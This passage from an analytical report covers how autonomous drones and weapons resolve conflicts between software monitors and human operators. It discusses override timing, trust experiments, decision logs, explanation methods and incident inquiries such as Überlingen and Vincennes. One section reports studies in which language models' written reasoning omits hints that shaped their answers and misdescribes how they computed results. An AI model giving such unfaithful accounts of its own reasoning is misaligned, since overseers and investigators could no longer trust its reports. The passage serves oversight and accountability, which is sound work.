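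By 2023 the system had saved 13 pilots in 12 F-16s, according to Hobbs and Li. The total may have risen since, as the system remains in service. *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Teichmann, 2026) shows a technician maintaining it in New Mexico in March 2026. The count is good evidence that the system works, because each rescue is a specific flight that would probably have ended in a crash. It doesn't include nuisance activations or crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it can't show how well the designers balanced the two risks.

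### The Überlingen collision

Auto GCAS has a clear ranking between pilot and machine, which the crews in a 2002 civil collision lacked. On the night of 1 July, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching the same point at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a traffic monitor that issues commands to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The two units coordinate by radio so that one commands a climb and the other a descent.

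The conflict developed in under a minute:

1. About 43 seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend.
2. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.
3. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who could not see the TCAS commands and repeated his order.
4. Both aircraft descended and collided at about 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

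Either the controller's order or the TCAS commands alone would probably have prevented the collision. If both crews had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed away from the Boeing. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended below it. Testing the controller's order and the TCAS commands separately would have revealed no fault in either.

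German investigators found the rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's flight manual treated the controller's instructions as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. Two Japanese airliners had already nearly collided in January 2001, after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS.

In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets civil aviation standards, made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS command even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The controller must stop directing the aircraft until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

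This rule ranks TCAS above the controller but lets the pilot refuse its commands. The ranking makes sense because TCAS has more recent information than the controller's radar and coordinates both aircraft. The rule is a weaker argument for ranking software above people where the software lacks these advantages. It also depends on both crews obeying it, so engineers later improved TCAS's ability to reverse its commands when one aircraft does not comply.

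Like the Zurich controller, a drone operator could easily order a descent without knowing that the drone's traffic monitor has just requested a climb. Showing the operator each monitor's request would reduce this risk, provided it arrives in time.

### Whether an override can arrive in time

Suppose a drone's radio link has a total delay of 1.5 seconds, for the video to reach the operator and the command to travel back. The operator needs another 5 seconds to notice a problem and decide what to do. The override reaches the drone 6.5 seconds after the problem first appears on camera, too late to stop an event that was 6 seconds away. At 300 km/h, the drone travels about 540 metres in that time.

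Many real overrides will take longer. If the drone needs 2 seconds to turn away, the operator needs at least 8.5 seconds of warning. If three drones send alerts together and the operator spends 5 seconds on each, the third drone receives its command after 16.5 seconds. A faster link would help only a little, because noticing and deciding take up most of the time. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the operator could stop the event 6 seconds away but not one 4 seconds away.

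Auto GCAS's late intervention is hard to copy on a drone. An F-16 pilot feels the recovery begin and can cancel it at once. If a drone's monitor acts three seconds before impact, the recovery is over before the operator can react. Designers can make the monitor act earlier, which causes more nuisance activations, or accept that the operator can't override it.

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, proposes that a system should pause before any high-stakes action and abort if no authorisation arrives in time. He argues that a system that finishes an action before anyone can intervene has in practice acted without the commander's authority. He would also put the authorisation check outside the AI model, because an enemy who can deceive the model may be able to make it bypass its own safeguards.

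Oktenli doesn't specify how long the pause should be. Based on the figures above, it would have to exceed 6.5 seconds. A ten-second pause would matter little when the target is a parked truck, but a ship can't wait ten seconds to fire at a missile that will hit it in six.

Ships' close-in guns, such as Phalanx and Goalkeeper, rely mainly on limits that operators set beforehand. Schraagen explains that the guns fire at anything whose speed and approach angle fall within set ranges, including friendly objects. People supervise the guns and can physically disable them. But a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, so a supervisor who notices a mistake will probably be too late to stop the first engagement but may be able to stop the second.

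### Experiments on trust in AI advice

Operators who have enough time may still use it poorly. They may rely on software more than its accuracy justifies (automation bias) or reject its advice even when there is good reason to follow it (algorithm aversion).

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. Most then received advice, which could be wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and were allowed to change their answer. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with a moderate background, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most.

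Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. The differences are modest, though, and switching answers is an imperfect measure of automation bias because some of the advice was correct. Skill at the task mattered about as much as knowledge of AI. People who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every one right.

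In May 2025, researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the survey group. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the estimates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the survey group.

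Both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often, in 44.4 percent of trials for the cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. Some of these people may simply have been confident in their own answer. But rejecting correct information can be deadly too. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, in what Kahn and colleagues describe as a case of a crew rejecting correct output from Aegis. (The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, while sailors reported that it was descending.)

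The cadets also responded to evidence about the adviser's reliability. They switched in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training helps but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets volunteered, took the test three years after the public did, and had no lives at stake.

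*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger study, found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. Its researchers built a replica of a real military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), who did the work with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. More detailed information removed the gap, and the team found no automation bias.

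Removing the gap isn't necessarily an improvement, because an explanation that makes people approve more strikes is harmful if the targets are wrong. Shereshevsky also warns against relying on a single study. A commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether the participants behaved differently because researchers were watching, and quoted the paper's mention of reports that operators approved targets from Israel's Lavender system in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

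These experiments provide little evidence about how people supervise a system that acts by itself. Participants judged advice they were given, whereas a human on the loop has to notice an error unprompted and then stop it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their test could not measure this kind of failure. They also cite a review that found more automation bias when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so operators may become less watchful as a system improves.

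Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed US officers about what makes them trust AI in strategic decisions. The findings are useful for designing training, but officers' stated attitudes are weaker evidence than how they behave when the AI's advice is wrong.

### Supervision in Ukraine

In his Lieber Institute article on battlefield cells, Carey argues that human approval of every lethal engagement is "effectively dead" because of the war in Ukraine. Approval needs a working link, time to decide and an operator who can give the decision enough attention. Carey cites a Ukrainian commander who describes a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front where drones make movement close to suicidal. Jamming there routinely cuts the link, and operators report more engagements than they can properly review.

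Many drones finish their attack automatically once the operator has locked on to a target, often while the drone is still hundreds of metres from it. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers the last 300 metres in six seconds. With the delays assumed above, an override would arrive half a second late even if the link survived.

Carey argues that a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions is worse than none, because an operator who approves targets in seconds merely signs off on the machine's judgement. This goes too far, since an operator who catches one mistake in five still prevents some deaths. Nominal approval becomes worse than none if commanders rely on it and drop other protections, such as limits on where a drone may attack.

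Carey accepts that approval still works in some settings. Operators can still consider each attack when they are away from heavy jamming or when their drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect. The Cipher Brief adds that people decide how to allocate scarce munitions among the targets that the Avengers platform finds. They have a real choice even if nobody can examine every target closely, because the shortage forces them to reject most of the list.

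The Cipher Brief reports that in late 2025, armed Ukrainian ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days while people controlled them remotely from safe locations. Crews reloaded the robots every 48 hours. This suggests that remote control can last for weeks near the front, at least for slow machines defending a fixed position. It is weaker evidence for fast attack drones, whose operators have much less time to react.

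Neither article reports how often Ukrainian operators reject a recommendation, or how often they are right to do so. Militaries could measure this by adding known false targets to operators' queues during exercises. If an operator caught all of 59 false targets, that would support a miss rate below 5 percent at 95 percent confidence, but only at the pace of the exercise. The same operator may miss many if targets arrive every five seconds instead of every minute.

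## Recording a choice so that it can be explained

When an override comes too late, people can only examine the software's choice afterwards. Suppose a drone dives into a hillside to avoid another aircraft. Its decision log stores the inputs, the competing commands, the rule applied and the action taken. The entry for the rule is "highest consequence first", which may be accurate and still leave the commander with little idea of why the drone crashed.

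### Three meanings of "why"

A commander who asks why the drone dived could be asking any of three questions, and each needs different evidence.

| Question | Evidence | Answer in the hillside case |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule did the software apply? | The decision log and the rules loaded that day | Highest consequence first, so the traffic monitor beat the terrain monitor |
| Why did the inputs look as they did? | Sensor recordings, the classifier, its training data and its test results | The classifier scored the other aircraft as probably crewed |
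| Why did people rank the rules that way? | Requirements, hazard analyses, minutes of meetings and approvals | The designers put people before property |

Finding the rule behind a choice is usually the easiest part of explaining it, provided the software recorded the rule. If the designers left some rules unranked, as rulebooks allow, the software also has to log how it broke any tie between them.

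Investigators need more than the log to explain the inputs, because the software may have applied the right rule to incorrect information about its surroundings. A low sun may have hidden part of the other aircraft, or the training examples may have contained few aircraft of that type. In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2021) argues that data problems make some failures of autonomous systems both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. For example, engineers can know that a classifier will misidentify some aircraft without knowing which ones.

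Data from the aircraft cannot explain why people chose the ranking, because the aircraft never carried that information. NASA's EVAA, for example, takes its consequence weights from outside. Graham Warwick recalled on the Aviation Week podcast that some people had worried about NASA's test flights disturbing wild animals, and that Skoog wanted to build their concern into the rules. If a drone swerved around a herd ten years later, its log might show a high consequence score for that patch of desert, but anyone trying to find out who had asked for that score would need the minutes of a meeting.

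The same applies to rules about harm. Military Times reports that Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that if commanders decide a certain level of civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within a framework that people defined. A log can show that a strike stayed below the limit, but whoever set the limit has to explain why they chose it.

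Civil aviation has started to ask for some of this explanation before an aircraft flies. A 2026 ASTM guide offers methods for explaining to regulators what the automation on a highly autonomous aircraft does and what the pilot still does, including when something fails. Design records written for that purpose would also be useful after a crash, if the manufacturer keeps them.

### Four obstacles

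Learned classifiers often contain no readable reasons for their outputs. Engineers could log every number inside a neural network without finding anything like "crewed, because it has a cockpit". Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) points out that nothing in a learned component's source code traces back to a requirement, so engineers can't find the reason there either. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that small changes in the input can produce substantially different outputs, so a second picture of the same aircraft may not help much.

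Optimisers raise a different problem, because every step of the calculation may be readable even though no single factor explains the choice. Suppose a drone's optimiser compares a left turn with a climb by adding up penalties. The turn is better by 2 points on traffic, 3 on fuel and 2 on staying close to the operator's order. It is worse by 3 on terrain and 3 on the border, so it wins by 7 − 6 = 1 point. If any one of the traffic, fuel or operator terms were removed, the climb would win. An official who says only that the drone turned left to avoid traffic is therefore telling the truth but misleading people, because the fuel and operator terms were also necessary to the result.

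The result can also depend on when each program's request arrives. Suppose the arbitration software checks for requests every 100 milliseconds. The terrain monitor's request to climb arrives 5 milliseconds before a check, and the traffic monitor's request to descend arrives 5 milliseconds after it. The software finds only the first request, so the drone starts to climb. If the switch is latched, the drone finishes the climb before the software responds to the traffic monitor's request. If a busy processor had delayed the terrain monitor's request by 10 milliseconds, the software would have found both requests at the next check and chosen the descent.

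Engineers easily miss such effects when they read stored data. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes three years of work on monitors for the German air-taxi maker Volocopter. Most time-related behaviour appeared only when the team ran a monitor together with simulated systems, and replays on the aircraft's actual hardware revealed more.

Finally, investigators may not get the records at all. Uncompressed high-definition video takes up about 187 megabytes a second, or 670 gigabytes an hour, so many recorders will overwrite old footage. A drone that has lost its link can't send its log home, so investigators may have to recover the log from wreckage. Encrypting the log keeps an enemy who captures the drone from learning its rules, but investigators then need the key to read it. Secrecy rules may keep the log from anyone outside the military,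 and a contractor may hold the only software that can decode it.

Records also disappear for lack of funding. Even a perfect log on the aircraft is of limited use without a database to hold it. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that funding had ended for a platform meant to manage data on civilian harm.

### Whether good test results are enough

*The Black Box, Unlocked*, UNIDIR's introduction to predictability and understandability in military AI, treats the two as separate properties (Holland Michel, 2020). People want military AI to do what they expect, and to do it for reasons they can understand, but a system can have either property without the other. A network that identifies tanks correctly in 999 tests out of 1,000 is fairly predictable even if nobody understands it, and some people would accept a system nobody can explain if it did well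 enough in tests. In the timing example above, an engineer can understand every line of the program and still be unable to predict whether the drone will climb.

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, argues against relying on tests alone in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), because a system may reach right answers for wrong reasons and then apply the same logic to a new case with disastrous results. For example, a classifier might have learned to recognise crewed aircraft by the blue sky behind them because its training photographs of crewed aircraft were taken in good weather.

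Boothby argues that people can identify, understand and learn from a human error, but that this may be impossible with an error made by AI. This seems to overstate slightly how well human errors can be understood, because people often give sincere but wrong accounts of their own decisions. Still, a commander can question, retrain or ground a pilot, and each of those is easier when the cause of the mistake is known. Test results are a reasonable basis for deciding whether to use a system, but they help much less with correcting it after a failure, because a failure rate doesn't identify a cause.

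The campaign group Article 36 wants the law to require that weapons be explicable. Its paper *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* argues that this would prohibit some ways of building weapons and help courts to judge the use of others. The effect would depend on the definition. Requiring that a person be able to follow the whole computation would rule out most neural networks, but many weapons containing them might qualify if investigators only had to be able to replay a choice and find what changed it. "Transparency" is no more precise. According to *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, the term covers explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability, so a government could promise transparency without agreeing to provide logs.

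### Explanation methods and how to test them

A post-hoc explanation is one that a person or program produces after the software has made a decision. It is faithful if it matches how the software made that decision. An unfaithful explanation can still sound convincing, so researchers need ways to test explanations for faithfulness as well as ways to produce them.

Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs. Suppose a classifier uses an aircraft's size and speed to estimate the chance that it is crewed. It gives 0.62 with both inputs, 0.50 with size alone, 0.40 with speed alone and 0.30 with neither. Speed adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.12 if it comes after size, an average of 0.11. Size adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.22 if it comes after speed, an average of 0.21. These averages, known as Shapley values, add up to 0.32, the difference between the score with both inputs and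 the score with neither. For images, attribution usually produces a map that highlights the pixels with the most influence. Such a map might highlight the aircraft's nose without showing whether the network responded to a cockpit, a shadow or a patch of paint.

Counterfactuals describe a change that would have led to a different choice, such as "with a score below 0.50, the drone would have climbed". They suit priority rules because people can check them by running the software again. But one decision usually has many counterfactuals, and whoever picks one can make the weather, the operator or the manufacturer appear to be the cause. Some describe impossible inputs, such as an airliner two metres long.

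A simpler stand-in model imitates the original in a form people can read, such as a short list of rules. It may be accurate on average but wrong in many of the cases that matter most. Suppose a stand-in agrees with the classifier on 9,500 of 10,000 aircraft, but 400 of the 500 disagreements fall among the 1,000 aircraft that score close to the threshold. It then agrees with the classifier in 95 percent of all cases but only 60 percent of the close ones, which investigators are most likely to ask about.

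Language models can explain a recorded choice in fluent prose. Some designs have a model summarise the log, so a reader can check each sentence against an entry. Others have a model that took part in the decision explain its own output, and that explanation is much harder to check.

The most common test of an attribution is deletion. If a map highlights the aircraft's wing, researchers cover the wing with a grey square and run the classifier again. A fall in the score from 0.62 to 0.35 supports the explanation, provided that covering a random patch of the same size changes the score much less. But the training images probably included no aircraft with grey squares on them, so the score may fall because the picture is unusual.

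Another test replaces a network's learned numbers with random ones. When Adebayo and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), some popular methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps can't have depended much on what the network had learned. Researchers can also plant a cause, for instance by training a classifier to rely on a small mark in the corner of each picture, and then check whether the explanation reveals the mark. This is probably the most convincing test, because the researchers know the right answer, but a method that finds a planted mark may still miss a subtler cause.

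### DARPA's programme

From 2017 to 2021, the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran the largest early effort to make AI explainable. Eleven teams built systems that either analysed data, such as images and video, or controlled simulated autonomous machines. A twelfth group studied the psychology of explanation. One team, at the Californian laboratory PARC, worked on simulated drones that delivered supplies in the mountains, and asked users to decide which of two drones was better for each mission.

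The teams generally compared people who used a system with explanations and people who used it without them. They measured users' satisfaction, trust and performance, and how well users could predict what the system would do. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective by the programme's managers and colleagues, reports that the studies had about 12,700 participants. Most took part unsupervised, many of them online.

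Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and could reduce it by giving people too much to take in. They were more useful when the AI was wrong. Gunning and colleagues concluded that no single method suits every user and task.

These results support giving a drone operator a short message and an investigator a detailed file. They provide less evidence about whether an explanation is faithful, because people can like an explanation, and even perform better with it, when it doesn't match what the system computed. The programme also ended before language models became the obvious tool for producing explanations.

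### Whether language models report their real reasons

A model's written reasoning should be treated with caution as a record of its choice, because it can omit what influenced the answer. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. A targeting assistant that did the same might identify a lorry from a label left in the file, but explain the identification by the shape of the cab.

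In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model instead described carrying the one, the standard method taught in school. Since the answer was correct and the method was familiar, a reader without access to the network would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

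More encouragingly, in *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and colleagues trained models to choose between options, such as flats, using hidden weights for each feature, and then asked the models how much each feature had counted. Their answers tracked the real weights fairly well and improved with training. The task is similar to explaining a choice made by an optimiser with many terms. But the researchers could check the answers because they knew the true weights, which nobody knows for an ordinary model in a command post.

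Newer models have replaced all of these, and they may be better or worse at reporting their reasons. The military evidence from 2026 is more limited. Boothby notes that a team at Loughborough University has reported progress towards more transparent systems, though he thinks it unclear how much progress the field has made. Chapa told Congress that some systems may still be hard to audit after the fact. More detail made people more willing to approve strikes in the Israeli targeting experiments described earlier, though those experiments did not test faithfulness. This finding and the hint experiments are reasons to treat a language model's account of its own decision as a lead for investigators to check, and to keep it out of the log's factual fields.

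### What the log should contain

*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) proposed that robots carry the equivalent of a flight recorder to continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states. A log of conflicting commands needs at least the following fields. The last column gives their values for the drone that hit the hillside.

| Field | What to store | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When each sensor took its reading, when the message arrived and when the software read it, all on one synchronised clock | 14:03:07.200, error below 1 millisecond |
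| Software version | Exact versions of the program, classifier, rules, thresholds and map | Rules version 12, crewed-aircraft threshold 0.50 |
| Inputs | Every value used in the choice, with its confidence and age | Other aircraft crewed: 0.62 |
| Competing commands | Every request, including those that lost, with its source, deadline and consequence | Terrain: climb, 4 seconds, loss of drone. Traffic: descend, 6 seconds, loss of life. Operator: hold course |
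| Rule applied | The deciding rule and any tie-break | Highest consequence first, no tie-break needed |
| Action | The command sent to the controls and the aircraft's response | Descend |
| Operator display | What the screen showed, and when | "Descending for traffic", after 0.8 seconds |
| Override attempts | Every attempt, including any that came late, failed or met a refusal | Ground station sent "climb"; drone received nothing |

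A common clock matters because the records come from several machines. If two aircraft approach each other at 250 metres per second, a clock error of half a second moves one of them by 125 metres in the reconstruction, which could make a near miss look like a collision.

Recording the losing commands matters because two different choices can produce the same manoeuvre. In *Resilient Shield*, Logan (2025) describes a flight test of monitors that Shield AI is developing with Skoog's new company. With traffic to the right and terrain also in the way, the aircraft turned left and climbed. The software may have looked for a manoeuvre that satisfied both monitors, or it may have obeyed one monitor, whose manoeuvre happened to suit the other. The flight path alone can't show which happened, and neither can a log that stores only the winning command. The difference would matter on a later flight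 if the two monitors needed opposite turns.

The display and override fields help investigators and also protect operators. Without them, an inquiry could blame an operator for ignoring a warning that never appeared on the screen. The ground station and the drone should each keep a record, because an override lost in transmission appears in only one of the two records.

Aviv Bar Zohar developed a proposal called LEGIT in his doctoral research at Reichman University. He wants records of an autonomous strike to also show the last meaningful human decision, what people permitted the weapon to do, what it did, and whether that matched the mission, the rules of engagement and the law. This requires the log to include the mission orders and their expiry times. Bar Zohar adds that operators don't need to read every line of code, but investigators need meaningful evidence. He presents LEGIT as a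 research proposal, not an established standard.

Saving storage is a weak reason to leave fields out. If each entry takes two kilobytes and the software writes ten a second, an hour of decisions takes up 72 megabytes. Raw video takes far more space, but designers could protect just the 30 seconds around each conflict from overwriting, which would take less than six gigabytes per conflict even without compression. They can also make tampering detectable by storing in each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone deletes or alters an entry, the codes no longer match, provided a copy of the latest code is kept somewhere else.

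### Replaying the hillside crash

Replay means running the logged inputs through the same software again, with or without changes, to find what caused a choice. The hillside crash is a simpler version of the earlier case with four conflicting commands, and it doesn't involve the border. The rules put the danger with the most serious consequence first. If two dangers have equally serious consequences, the one that will arrive sooner comes first.

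1. Investigators run the log unchanged. The drone should descend again. If it doesn't, the log is missing an input or the result depends on timing, and they have to sort that out before trusting any other run.
2. They change one value, the classifier's score, from 0.62 to 0.48. The software now treats the other aircraft as uncrewed, so both dangers count as the loss of a drone. The terrain is four seconds away and the traffic six, so the terrain monitor wins and the drone climbs.
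3. They restore the score and change other values one at a time. With the score at 0.62, making the hillside eight seconds away instead of four changes nothing, because loss of life still outranks loss of a drone.
4. They change the threshold.

| Score | Threshold | Traffic counts as | Deciding rule | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.50 | Loss of life | Highest consequence | Descend |
| 0.48 | 0.50 | Loss of a drone | Soonest danger | Climb |
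| 0.62 | 0.65 | Loss of a drone | Soonest danger | Climb |
| 0.48 | 0.09 | Loss of life | Highest consequence | Descend |

The log correctly records the priority rule, but that rule was the same in all four runs, and the classification determined the outcome. Investigators who relied only on the log might change the ranking when the fault, if there was one, lay in the score or the threshold.

To examine the score, they need the stored images and the same version of the classifier. They could mask a shadow or brighten the sky and see whether the score falls below 0.50. They should also check whether the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 62 of every 100 aircraft with a score of 0.62 are crewed. If only 20 are, the score overstates the chance that an aircraft is crewed, whichever features of this image produced it.

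The threshold is the weaker part of the design. A cut-off of 0.50 makes sense if mistaking a crewed aircraft for a drone is as bad as the opposite mistake. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold should be 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 percent, by the same reasoning as in the earlier calculation of when to fire. The drone should then descend at 0.48 as well as at 0.62. So the descent looks right, but the climb in the second run looks wrong because the software would have ignored a 48 percent chance that people were on board. The design records may explain why anyone chose 0.50, which may have been the default.

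Replay can show what the software would have chosen at the moment of conflict, but what would have happened after a different choice can only be simulated. For example, no log can show whether the other aircraft would have turned away if the drone had climbed.

### Explaining a choice during the flight

NASA has tried to give operators an explanation during the flight. EVAA's Intent Manager takes information from the software that chooses between monitors and passes it to people. In slides by Hook and Skoog, it sends this information to voice, sound and lighting systems as well as the ground control station. The lights and sounds could presumably also warn people near the drone, who have no screen.

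A picture can sometimes explain a manoeuvre faster than words. In a simulator image that NASA published, a ground-collision display shows a pilot in the mountains that flying straight ahead or turning right will not clear the terrain, but turning left will. The display explains a left turn before it happens and shows the pilot which orders the monitor would oppose.

Mikaelian and colleagues, in *Design and Evaluation of Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture's (EVAA) Intent Manager Interface*, aimed to extend this approach with separate displays of the workable manoeuvres for avoiding terrain and for avoiding other aircraft. They planned simulations with human operators and questionnaires on workload, usability and display quality. They wanted operators to trust the system as much as it deserved, but their poster reports no results. The questionnaires would not be enough to test that aim,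 because researchers would need to include some wrong manoeuvres and count how often operators noticed them.

Formally specified monitors are stricter. Engineers write each condition in a precise language, and a program translates it into a working monitor. Baumeister and colleagues used a language called RTLola, in which every warning comes from a stated condition and carries a message for the operator. One of their examples calculates a drone's average altitude over the past minute, once a second, and triggers a warning if the average exceeds 300. If the drone has been flying steadily at 280 metres and jumps to 330, the average passes 300 only after 24 seconds at the new height. Anyone with the specification can work out why the warning appeared then, even if it seemed late or wrong to the operator.

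The same monitor can run before, during and after a flight. Baumeister and colleagues first ran their monitors on old log files, where one marked the moments when it could not determine the aircraft's phase of flight. They later ran that monitor in a ground station during test flights of a cargo drone. Its specification stayed the same, and only the software connecting it to each data source changed. An operator's live warning and an investigator's replay can therefore use the same definition of danger. Not every monitor in the project was tested in flight, and the method explains only conditions that engineers can write down. It could report that a crewed-aircraft score had passed 0.50, but not why the classifier produced that score.

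Explanations during flight are also subject to the same time limit as overrides. The drone above the hillside had four seconds, too few for an operator who needs five to react, so these explanations will probably help only in slower conflicts.

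## Investigating an incident

After a drone crashes or a battery shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators usually have to work from partial recordings from several machines and from witnesses who may fear punishment, because complete decision logs are rare. They first need to find out whether any commands conflicted and, if so, which ones. In most of the best-documented shootdowns, people or software had misidentified a friendly or civilian aircraft before any conflict over commands could arise.

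### The steps of an inquiry

1. Preserve the data, including the exact software version and the records of neighbouring units.
2. Build one timeline from all the clocks.
3. Find the competing commands, including any that lost or never arrived.
4. Replay the logged inputs, first unchanged and then with one change at a time.
5. Interview the people involved about what they saw, heard and expected.
6. Separate the causes of the outcome from the question of blame.
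7. Publish the findings, with as few deletions as security allows.

Investigators should first copy the computer's temporary memory and the software that made the choice, before anyone repairs the system. Restarting the computer can erase the memory, and a routine update can replace the software.

Investigators need to correct for differences between the machines' clocks before they put logged events in order. Suppose messages logged by both machines show that a ship's clock was 2.5 seconds ahead of a drone's at the start of a flight and 3.1 seconds ahead an hour later. If the drift was steady, the ship's clock was 2.8 seconds ahead at 12:30, halfway through that hour. The ship logged an order to cease fire at 12:30:05.0, and the drone logged a launch at 12:30:03.0. On the drone's clock, the ship sent the order at 12:30:02.2, which was 0.8 seconds before the launch, although the uncorrected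 logs put it two seconds after. Investigators then have to find out whether the drone received the order in time.

Time zones cause larger errors. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) puts the loss of the three jets at 11:03 p.m. Eastern time on 1 March, which was 7:03 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait. Published accounts use both dates.

Even a complete log contains only the commands that somebody sent, so investigators should also look for commands that somebody should have sent but didn't.

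Investigators should interview people twice, first within hours of the incident and again after the replay. The first interview can't wait for the replay, because that may take weeks and memories fade. A sailor who watches the recording before the first interview may also mistake what it shows for their own memory of the incident.

Investigators can identify causes by asking whether the shot would still have happened without each failure. If it would not have, that failure was a cause, and there may be several. Blame depends on other things, such as what a person knew and could reasonably have done. Witnesses will probably talk more freely to an inquiry that isn't seeking someone to punish, but such an inquiry may also miss misconduct.

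The US Army investigated an Iranian drone strike that killed six soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait in March 2026. An official told the Associated Press that investigators had concentrated on the facts and circumstances, and that examining wrongdoing would have required a different approach, according to The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*. The lack of any recommended disciplinary action is therefore weak evidence that nobody did anything wrong.

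The Port Shuaiba report also shows why inquiries should publish evidence as well as conclusions, because readers of a one-page summary would not have found the conflict between the two. The report runs to nearly 400 pages, more than 50 of them completely blanked out, and the Associated Press obtained it after the Army gave it to the soldiers' families. It concludes that the Army made "every effort" to prevent casualties, but the Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that this conflicts with some of the sworn statements in the same document.

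### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards the ship. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. They sent radio warnings, got no answer and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with the data the ship's Aegis system had recorded. Sailors had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. The recording showed it climbing steadily through about 12,000 feet at a normal speed for an airliner, with its transponder sending a civilian code.

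The recording showed what the aircraft did, but not why several people reported the opposite. Fogarty's team thought that stress and expectation might have led sailors to distort the data without realising it. The displays made this easier because the large screens did not show altitude. Sailors had to read it from a small display and compare successive figures themselves, which is much harder during a gun battle than at a desk. For example, a reading of 11,000 feet followed by one of 11,500 feet twenty seconds later meant that the aircraft was climbing at 1,500 feet a minute.

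Another possible explanation is a change of track number. The network gave the airliner a new number during the flight and reused the old one for a US aircraft that was descending far away, so anyone who looked up the old number would have read the wrong aircraft's height. This would reconcile some of the testimony with the recording, but nobody has proved that it accounts for the reports.

One sailor also reported a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He had probably left his equipment set to query the area around the airfield, so it picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The equipment reported a real signal, but he attributed it to the wrong aircraft. Kahn and colleagues' description of the Vincennes crew as rejecting correct output from Aegis therefore fits the altitude reports better than the F-14 code.

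The captain, not Aegis, decided to fire, based on a mistaken identification, so no ranking of commands caused the shootdown. Even the ship's position took years to become clear to the public. In 1992, Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US officer at the time of the shootdown, acknowledged on television that Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired.

### Two Patriot shootdowns, 2003

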